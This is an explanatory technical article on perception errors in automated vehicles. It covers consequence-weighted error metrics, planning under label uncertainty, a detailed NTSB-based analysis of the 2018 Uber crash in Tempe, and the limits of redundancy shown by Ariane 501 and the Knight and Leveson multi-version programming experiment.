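A confusion matrix is an estimate from a limited test set. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies a similar method to a system that steers aircraft along taxiways, with error rates measured on 11,108 inputs. It adds confidence intervals, so the result is a range whose width depends on the amount of test data. The range would be wide for people pushing bicycles, who may appear only a few times in a test set.

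### Scoring errors by their consequences

Other researchers keep the familiar detection scores but give more weight to errors that matter for driving. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes a measure called Critical Average Precision. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes a related model that gives an object more weight if it is close, on a collision course or likely to collide soon.

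Kaul and colleagues convert each error into a physical quantity. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment while the software failed to detect it. For a phantom (a reported object that doesn't exist), they estimate how much speed the car would have lost by braking for it.

They applied these measures to three perception systems on recordings from nuScenes and a second dataset, Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT reported fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms required more braking, with a total speed loss of about 60,200 metres per second against 40,000. One of AB3DMOT's phantoms stayed in front of the car for 19 seconds and never required braking of more than 1.6 metres per second squared, but the total speed loss was 7.2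 metres per second.

The errors above the thresholds weren't all dangerous either. The test for a possible collision ignored lanes, so it included vehicles on the other side of the road. About 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the path of the car carrying the sensors. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find cases worth examining, and advise against using them to certify a system as safe.

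*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how critical an object is by how severe a collision with it would be. It then counts the worst error in a scene sixteen times as much as an ordinary one, and the second worst four times as much, so a large number of correct detections can't hide one very bad miss.

Their severity estimate for pedestrians comes from accident data and depends on the car's speed and the person's age. For a person aged 40, the probability of a serious injury is:

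e^x / (1 + e^x), where x = −2.9893 + 0.0013 × speed² + 0.0286 × 40

If speed is in kilometres per hour, as the size of the coefficients suggests, the car in the crossing example has a 76% chance of seriously injuring the person if it hits them at its full 13.4 metres per second. Late braking reduces the impact speed to 7 metres per second and the chance of serious injury to 26%.

Gamerdinger and colleagues' method for rating how critical a pedestrian is seems less suited to the crossing example. Because pedestrians can turn in any direction, the method gives the maximum rating to anyone within four seconds' walk of the car, or 5.6 metres at 1.4 metres per second. The pedestrian in the example is far outside that radius, 57 metres ahead, when gentle braking would still be enough.

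Both of these recent metrics focus on objects that the software misses, and Kaul and colleagues' metric also covers objects that it falsely detects. Neither gives a separate score to a correctly placed box with the wrong label. A developer could easily adapt the braking calculation by finding the deceleration needed at the moment the label is corrected, as in the table for the crossing example. But the developer would have to run the prediction software with both labels to know whether the error had hidden a conflict.

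### Planning with more than one label

If the classifier passed on all its probabilities instead of only the top label, the planner could weigh the consequences of a wrong label. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) argued for detectors that report their uncertainty and proposed a score for how well they do it.

The decision can then depend on expected cost, which is the cost of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 times as much as a needless slowdown. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that the car will hit the person if they are a pedestrian and it doesn't brake, and that braking always prevents the collision. If p is the probability that the person is a pedestrian, braking pays when:

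p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 1

Braking has the lower expected loss for any p above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. In the near-tie from the previous section, the network gave the person a 0.46 probability of being a pedestrian and 0.48 of being a cyclist. A planner that received only "cyclist" would carry on, but one that received both probabilities would brake, because the expected loss is 4,600 for carrying on and 0.54 for braking.

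Not every pedestrian near the road is about to step into it, so the planner should use the probability of a collision. This is roughly the probability of each label multiplied by the probability of a conflict under that label's motion model, added up over the labels. If the classifier gives a person a 0.46 probability of being a pedestrian, and a pedestrian in that position crosses one time in a hundred, the pedestrian label contributes 0.0046, which is still 46 times the threshold.

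The first difficulty is calibration, because the decision now depends on very small probabilities. Suppose a network gives "cyclist" a score of 10 and "pedestrian" a score of 0. Softmax turns these into a pedestrian probability of 0.000045, which is below the threshold, so the car doesn't brake. If a developer corrects for overconfidence as described earlier, by dividing both scores by 2, the probability rises to 0.0067, well above the threshold, and the car brakes. Such small probabilities are also hard to check, because among 10,000 objects with a true pedestrian probability of 0.0001, only one on average would be a pedestrian.

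The second difficulty is that the car slows down too often. Suppose it passes 500 objects on a trip, and its software gives each one a 0.001 probability of being a pedestrian about to step out. Each probability exceeds the threshold, so the car slows down 500 times. The probabilities must be too high, since they imply that a car that never braked would have one collision every two trips, but the cost rule does not correct them. A cost of 1 is also too low for hard braking in traffic. Raising the cost of a needless stop to 100 raises the threshold to about 1%. Separate emergency-braking systems face a similar trade-off over false alarms.

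A planner can avoid some of this through contingency planning, which means choosing a first move that is acceptable under every plausible label and postponing the rest of the decision. In the crossing example, the car could brake at 1.6 metres per second squared for one second, slowing from 13.4 to 11.8 metres per second, while the software collects more evidence. If the person is a cyclist following the lane, the car speeds up again, having lost less than a metre of progress during the second of braking. If the person is a pedestrian, the car keeps braking at the same rate and stops just short of the crossing point.

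This works only while there is time for a mild response. With 2 seconds left and a delay of 0.3 seconds, stopping requires braking at 3.9 metres per second squared. If the label is still uncertain at that point, the planner must either brake hard, perhaps unnecessarily, or keep driving towards someone who may be crossing.

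## The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. As in the invented crossing example, the sensors detected the person early enough for the car to stop, but the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane. The software's rules for relabelled objects and for emergencies made the error harder to correct.

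The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's recorded data. It published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and further technical detail in its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 SUV to which Uber had added a lidar unit, eight radars, cameras and its own computers. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

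### The last 5.6 seconds

The SUV was travelling north at about 44 mph, in a 45 mph zone, in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking from the median on the SUV's left towards the kerb on its right, at a place with street lighting but no crosswalk. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead.

Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The NTSB log shows how the label and predicted path changed. "Left lane" here means the through lane next to the SUV's.

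| Seconds before impact | SUV's speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
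| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the difficulty of identifying objects, which it says is a challenge for any automated driving system. Distance and darkness probably contributed. The lidar first detected her about 99 metres away, near the limit of its stated range of just over 100 metres. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact. After the first radar detection, every label in the log came from lidar.

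By 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the SUV's lane. The software treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking to the right, so the plan would have taken the SUV towards where she was heading. At 1.2 seconds, the manoeuvre was no longer possible and the software registered an emergency.

The SUV hit her at 39 mph. It had been slowing gradually, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

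### Why the forecasts were wrong

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and from a goal that depended on its label. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. When an object's label changed, the software predicted a new path without using the object's earlier positions, so it had no speed or direction to work from. After every change of label except the last, it predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was.

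The label "other" had the same effect even when the label did not change. The software gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It then disregarded them unless they were already directly in the SUV's path.

The discarded history would have been very useful for predicting Herzberg's path. The NTSB's lane widths and positions put her about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and about 20 feet from it at 3.9 seconds, when she had just entered the left lane. She had covered about 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or roughly 1.8 metres per second. A straight-line forecast at that speed would have put her 6.9 metres further on, in the SUV's lane, when the SUV arrived.

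The SUV was then 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact, and braking at about 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. The positions are approximate, but a one-foot error in the first would not change the result. A forecast that ignored the label could have revealed the danger nearly four seconds before the crash.

The wrong label apparently contributed to the error, along with the discarded tracking history. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software could build up about a second of new history. Herzberg walked more than 1.5 metres sideways in that time, yet the software kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to the assumption that a bicycle follows its lane than to the movement the sensors had measured. Keeping the full history might have corrected the prediction, but only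 if the software had given that history more weight.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the crash to illustrate this difficulty. An investigator who sees only a wrong forecast cannot tell whether the prediction software is itself faulty or received a wrong label. The Tempe log contains evidence of both. The label supplied the wrong goal, and a rule in the prediction software removed the evidence against that goal.

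The correct label might not have been enough either. The software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still use a person's observed velocity to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it continued to label them a pedestrian. If the label had alternated between "pedestrian" and "bicycle", the software would have discarded the history again at each change.

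Accounts of the crosswalk rule differ. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could not label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. One passage in the NTSB final report could support that reading, since it says the software never labelled the victim correctly because there was no crosswalk. The report's later analysis says more specifically that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. This fits better with the description of how the software predicted the paths of pedestrians outside crosswalks.

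### One second without braking

Uber had limited its software's braking to a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a maximum jerk of 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a low limit makes braking build up smoothly but slowly. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency.

In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which could make the vehicle swerve or brake violently for no reason.

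The software did not alert the operator when the one-second suppression period began. IEEE Spectrum describes the alert and the suppression as happening together, but according to the NTSB log, the alert came at the end of that period, 0.2 seconds before impact.

After the one-second delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still avoid the collision. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually. It would not apply full braking merely to make an impact less severe.

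These rules left little chance of strong braking in a real emergency. A car must brake harder the less time it has left, so a collision that was unavoidable within the limits at the start of the one-second delay would usually still be unavoidable at the end. The exceptions were when the obstacle had moved or the software had found a way around it, so the software was most likely to brake hard when the danger had already eased.

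In Tempe, the danger persisted, and 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. A small communication delay makes it unclear whether the slowdown had begun when she took over.

### What immediate braking could have removed

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of what the software could have achieved by braking as soon as it registered the emergency. Under a constant jerk, deceleration builds up steadily from zero:

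speed removed = ½ × jerk × time²

If deceleration had increased from zero at 5 metres per second cubed for the 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have reached only 6 metres per second squared. The car would have slowed by ½ × 5 × 1.2², or 3.6 metres per second (about 8 mph).

Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. At that limit, the deceleration would reach its maximum of 7 metres per second squared after 0.35 seconds, and the SUV would have slowed by about 1.2 metres per second by then. Full braking for the remaining 0.85 seconds would slow it by another 6 metres per second, for a total of about 7.2 metres per second (16 mph).

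| Jerk limit | Time to reach full braking | Speed removed in 1.2 s | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s³ (at the time of the crash) | 1.4 s | About 8 mph | About 35 mph |
| 20 m/s³ (later) | 0.35 s | About 16 mph | About 27 mph |

A braking car also takes longer to reach the person, so it has more time to slow down. Allowing for this raises the estimated speed reduction to about 9 mph under the old limit and 20 mph under the new one. A delay before the brakes respond would lower both figures.

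For a 49-year-old, the severity formula from the previous section gives a 97% chance of serious injury at the actual impact speed of 39 mph. The chance is still about 93% at 35 mph and about 70% at 27 mph. Removing action suppression while keeping the old jerk limit would therefore have made only a modest difference.

Allowing the software to brake when it could only lessen an impact would have made almost no difference by itself. After the one-second wait, only 0.2 seconds remained before impact, and braking under the old jerk limit would have slowed the car by 0.1 metres per second. To reduce the impact speed substantially, Uber also needed to remove the wait and let the braking force build up faster.

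The tyres and road could have provided more braking than the software allowed. Tempe police found that the SUV could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, at the crash site.

### The braking system that Uber had switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes hard by itself when a collision appears imminent. Volvo's version, City Safety, could respond to pedestrians and cyclists, and it also warned the driver. It worked when a person drove the vehicle, but Uber had configured it to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving.

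Uber first told investigators that it wanted to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, according to Fortune (2018). The NTSB final report gives two more specific reasons from Uber and Volvo. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritise commands if Uber's software and Volvo's system both tried to brake.

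Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, using the SUV's known position and speed and 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles that matched the video. In the simulation, the system recognised that she was on a collision course when she was 50 metres away. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it.

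With no response from the driver, the simulated SUV avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The SUV could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Those assumptions matter because the road was dark and Uber's sensors had difficulty identifying the pedestrian. According to the NTSB, City Safety could also avoid or lessen a collision with a pedestrian only at speeds up to 43 mph, and 1.4 seconds before impact the SUV was travelling slightly faster than that.

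According to the same report, the system could reduce the vehicle's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would have left the SUV at about 15 mph. An impact below 10 mph would have required a larger reduction than the report describes, which is another reason for caution.

Physical tests give the result some support. Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, drove an XC90 at the same speed towards a dummy crossing a test track with a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. City Safety would probably have made the crash much less severe, but the 17 avoided collisions do not measure its success rate.

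### The operator's distraction

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her mobile phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the SUV was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where she had placed the phone. Her last long glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it.

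She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet Uber used to display and record trip information. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and investigators found that maximum braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it before it reached Herzberg. That estimate is conservative, because at the deceleration the police measured, the SUV needed about 22 metres to stop, so braking could have begun as late as 2.6 seconds after the curve.

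Visibility was better than the dark video recording suggests. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer in dark clothing stood at the roadside with a bicycle. A second officer, driving the SUV at 5 mph, could see the first from 637 feet away. The driver knew what to look for and was moving slowly, but 637 feet is nearly twice the distance at which the radar had first detected Herzberg.

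The operator had already completed this route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. It also says that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. So although her distraction was the probable cause, relying on one person to stay alert through hours of mostly uneventful driving was a weak safeguard.

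### Uber, Arizona and other contributing causes

The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment procedures, ineffective supervision of operators, and too little effort to prevent automation complacency. Its statement of probable cause does not include the software's misclassification of the pedestrian. Investigators expected a system under development to make errors, and faulted Uber for not managing the consequences.

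Uber had good reason to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Its vehicles had travelled this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians. The company trained operators for these encounters with moving dummies on a closed course, but its software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 who had broken the phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Yet supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from cameras inside the vehicles, and investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any of this operator's recordings before the crash.

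About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one. The second operator's main task had been to record unusual events, and Uber thought the tablet made this simple enough for one person. The change also removed someone who might have noticed the pedestrian or the operator's phone use.

According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving division had a technical team for system safety but no separate department for operational safety, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", in remarks quoted by the trade publication ISHN. Because several safeguards were weak or missing, it is debatable whether the crash counts as a single-point failure.

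The NTSB listed two further contributing factors, one of which was that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired. Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and investigators thought it might have affected her perception and judgement. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to it. But the median also had a decorative brick surface that looked like a path. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

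The other factor was Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. The state did not require Uber to apply for approval or submit a safety plan. IEEE Spectrum reported that a committee the governor had created to oversee self-driving vehicles met only twice. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators. It also recommended that the federal road safety regulator require companies to submit safety assessments for review.

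The NTSB does not decide legal liability. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had made these technical changes, according to the NTSB:

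- When an object's label changed, the software kept its earlier positions and used them to predict its path.
- The software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.
- Uber shortened the period of action suppression in steps and then removed it.
- The software could brake hard to lessen an impact that it could not prevent.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.
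- Volvo's collision warning and AEB stayed on while Uber's software was driving.

To make the last change possible, Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command would take priority. Within nine months, the companies had solved the technical conflicts that had led Uber to switch off AEB.

Uber also returned to two operators in each vehicle and installed a camera system that monitored the driver's attention. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The company created a separate safety department. In August 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reported that Uber had promised to publish more safety information about its self-driving cars.

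At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software to assess how its technical changes would have affected the crash. According to Uber, the new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at a distance of about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and predicted that she would cross the SUV's path. Uber said the software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. At the SUV's speed, stopping with 4 seconds left requires a deceleration of only about 2.5 metres per second squared.

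This result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, using software it had developed after the crash. The new version also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much each change helped. Most importantly, the software labelled Herzberg correctly, so testing the new rule for keeping tracking history would require giving it the old, changing labels and checking whether it still predicted that she would cross.

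Uber told investigators that removing action suppression had not led to more hard braking for false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. Under Uber's deceleration limit, a car can stop in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with about 29 metres from 45 mph, so at the lower speed it can wait to brake until an object is closer and easier to identify. These tests are therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms the new software would have produced at the speeds Uber's cars had driven in Tempe.

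## Single-point failures and independent failures

Whether the Tempe crash was a single-point failure depends on what else could have prevented the collision after the software assigned the wrong label. A series structure, or chain, fails if any one part fails. A redundant structure has several parts that do the same job, and it fails only if they all fail together.

The main driving system is a chain. Suppose each of its five stages makes a dangerous error on one demand in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion that calls for correct action, such as a person crossing ahead. If the errors are independent:

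probability that the chain fails = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵ ≈ 0.0005

The chain is about five times as likely to fail as any one stage. Real driving software does somewhat better because later stages sometimes compensate for earlier errors. For example, a tracker can smooth out a label that is wrong for a single frame.

Now suppose a car has two channels, each with its own sensors and software, and either can apply the brakes. Each fails on one demand in 10,000:

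probability that both fail = 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities gives one in 100 million, but this is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that when one channel fails, the other is no more likely to fail than usual.

The second channel also adds its own false alarms. If each channel brakes needlessly once in 10,000 kilometres, the car will do so about twice in that distance. A designer could remove most false alarms by requiring both channels to agree before the car brakes. But a failure of either channel would then be enough to cause a collision, so each would be a single point of failure.

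Adding a sensor doesn't necessarily add an independent way to detect road users. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, consider subsystems that can each trigger the detection of a road user without fusion or filtering. A camera and a lidar that feed the same neural network can't each do this, because the car still depends on that one network's label.

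### When failures share a cause

The beta-factor model is a simple way to account for common-cause failures. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables every channel at once, and that the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability p:

probability that both fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With p = 0.0001 and β = 5%, the first term is 0.000005 and the second is 0.000000009. The two channels fail together about 5 times in a million demands, about 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Shared causes account for 99.8% of these joint failures.

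| Number of channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in 200,000 |

In this model the third channel adds almost no protection, because the shared cause disables it along with the others. More elaborate models allow a shared cause to disable only some channels, which makes the third appear more useful. Either way, a designer who already has two channels usually gains more by making them less alike than by adding another copy.

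Two channels with no parts in common can still fail together because of a condition on the road, such as darkness. Suppose each channel fails once in 100 demands at night and once in 100,000 by day, a tenth of demands come at night, and the channels' failures are otherwise independent. Each channel then fails about once in 1,000 demands overall, so a developer who knew only that figure would expect both to fail together once in a million demands. The true rate is about 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 100,000.

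Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to work out how basic failures combine into a system failure. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) gives the example of two redundant sensors, each with its own software for classifying objects. A standard fault tree has the weakness of treating the conditions that trigger their errors as independent, even when they are related. The paper proposes a causal network instead, which can represent those relationships.

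Different types of sensor often fail under different conditions. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar still measures distance correctly. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the assumption that sensors fail independently holds reasonably well for isolated conditions like this. That assumption can be wrong when software freezes or delays the data before fusion, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor.

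Radar and lidar can also share a weakness. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that their algorithms sometimes have trouble separating stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same object. It concludes that using sensors that work on different principles can often reduce shared performance weaknesses but can't eliminate them.

### Thirty wrong frames in a row

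The same mistake can occur over time, when someone treats successive frames from one channel as if they were separate channels. Suppose a classifier gives a wrong label in 5% of frames and runs at ten frames per second. If the errors were independent, the probability of 30 wrong labels in a row would be:

0.05³⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁹

On that calculation, three seconds of continuous error would never happen. In Tempe, the software went 5.6 seconds without once producing the right label.

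But real errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. If a wrong label is followed by another wrong label 95% of the time, while the overall error rate stays at 5%, the probability of 30 wrong labels in a row is 0.05 × 0.95²⁹, or about 1%.

| Assumption about successive frames | Probability that all 30 are wrong |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | About 10⁻³⁹ |
| A wrong label follows a wrong label 95% of the time | About 1% |
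| Whatever label comes first persists | 5% |

Long runs of errors also matter for missed obstacles. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after the detector misses it in 9 consecutive frames, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed 5% of frames independently, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. With the 95% persistence of the previous example, the probability would be 2.6%.

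To decide how far a car must travel before a new frame counts as new evidence, Gottschalk and colleagues assumed that frames are strongly correlated within 1 metre of driving and that little correlation remains after 10 metres. They chose these distances, which they call ad hoc, to estimate how much test data developers would need. Using them to predict how long an error lasts would be risky. A car at 20 metres per second covers 60 metres in three seconds, which would count as six independent observations. If each had a 0.05 probability of error, the probability that all six were wrong would be 0.05⁶, or about 1 in 64 million, yet the wrong labels in Tempe lasted for about 107 metres.

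### Ariane 501

Mechanical parts wear out at different times, so a spare usually works when the original breaks. But a copy of a program contains the same errors, so it gives the same wrong answer to the same input.

The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one running as a backup. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, both units shut down about 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

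The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the error to a single operation, the conversion of a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The number was larger than 32,767, the most that integer could hold. The engineers had taken the software almost unchanged from Ariane 4, whose early flight path produced much lower horizontal velocities.

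When the conversion failed, each unit stopped its processor, as its specification required. The backup stopped in the 72-millisecond cycle before the active unit, so the main computer had nothing to switch to when the active unit failed. It treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Stopping the processor was a sensible response to a random hardware fault, since the backup would then take over. The board found that the Ariane programme had concentrated on random failures, and that as a result a software error had switched off two healthy units. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to limit the load on the computer. They had wrongly reasoned that the other three were safe.

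The second unit was therefore a backup against random faults but not against an unexpectedly large number. An automated car with two computers running the same classifier would have the same weakness, because both would give a person pushing a bicycle the same wrong label.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

If copies of a program share their errors, an alternative is N-version programming, in which separate teams write separate programs and engineers combine the programs' outputs by vote. In the 1980s, its advocates expected programs written independently to fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that expectation.

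Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program took simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

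Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 126 times, a figure derived from the paper's test statistic. It happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Two of the programs show how this happened. The task required checking whether three points lie on a straight line. There are two such cases, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one programmer handled only one of them. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 0.009.

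The mistakes had little to do with shared training. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. Classifying a person pushing a bicycle may well be one of these harder parts.

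Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students in the experiment had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a later UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare.

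Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The later UCLA experiment had counted identical faults but not tested whether failures coincided, and different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose development process closely resembled the one at UCLA. The analysis of that experiment, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

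The reply seems convincing on the narrow question of independence. It doesn't show that writing several programs is useless, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that it was. Their reply includes failure rates for single programs and for groups of three, which fail if at least two of their programs do. The last column below is a rough calculation, 3 × p², that assumes all programs fail equally often.

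| Experiment | Average failure rate of one program | Average failure rate of three together | Three together, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 0.0000015 |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Three programs failed about 17 times less often than one in the first experiment and 30 times less often in the second. But they failed about 27 times as often as independence would predict in the first experiment, and about twice as often in the second. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction for shared errors. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports a similar pattern across experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others, in which diversity can help a great deal but usually much less than independence would predict.

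One of the criticisms is more relevant to cars than to the original experiment. Mark Joseph, another former student of Avizienis, objected to counting a system as failed when its programs gave different wrong answers, because the disagreement would reveal the error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a missile interceptor, but some systems have a safe response to disagreement. Their original paper describes railway software in the Gothenburg area that runs two programs and turns the signals red if the results differ. A car can slow down when its channels give different results, although stopping abruptly on a busy road can also be dangerous.

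### Why it is tempting to assume independence

Independence makes safety much cheaper to demonstrate. Gottschalk and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of failure-free trials needed to show that a failure is rare enough:

trials needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / highest acceptable probability

To show with 95% confidence that two channels fail together no more than once in 100 million demands, a developer needs about 300 million demands without a joint failure. If the developer may assume that the channels fail independently, they only need to show that each channel fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. That takes about 37,000 failure-free demands per channel, at the slightly higher confidence that testing two channels requires, so assuming independence reduces the testing by more than 99.9%.

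Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly demonstrating that an automated car's perception is safe enough would take between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion labelled frames. They conclude that this is largely infeasible.

Developers can't easily test the independence assumption either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. To find out how often two very reliable channels fail together, a developer would have to observe joint failures, which would again require the 300 million demands.

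### Do neural networks make the same mistakes?

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of different neural networks coincide. They trained networks to classify small images, including handwritten characters, and varied the training data, the network design and the random starting values. Even the most different networks had an error correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means the networks always fail together.

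For two networks with the same error rate p and an error correlation of ρ:

probability that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

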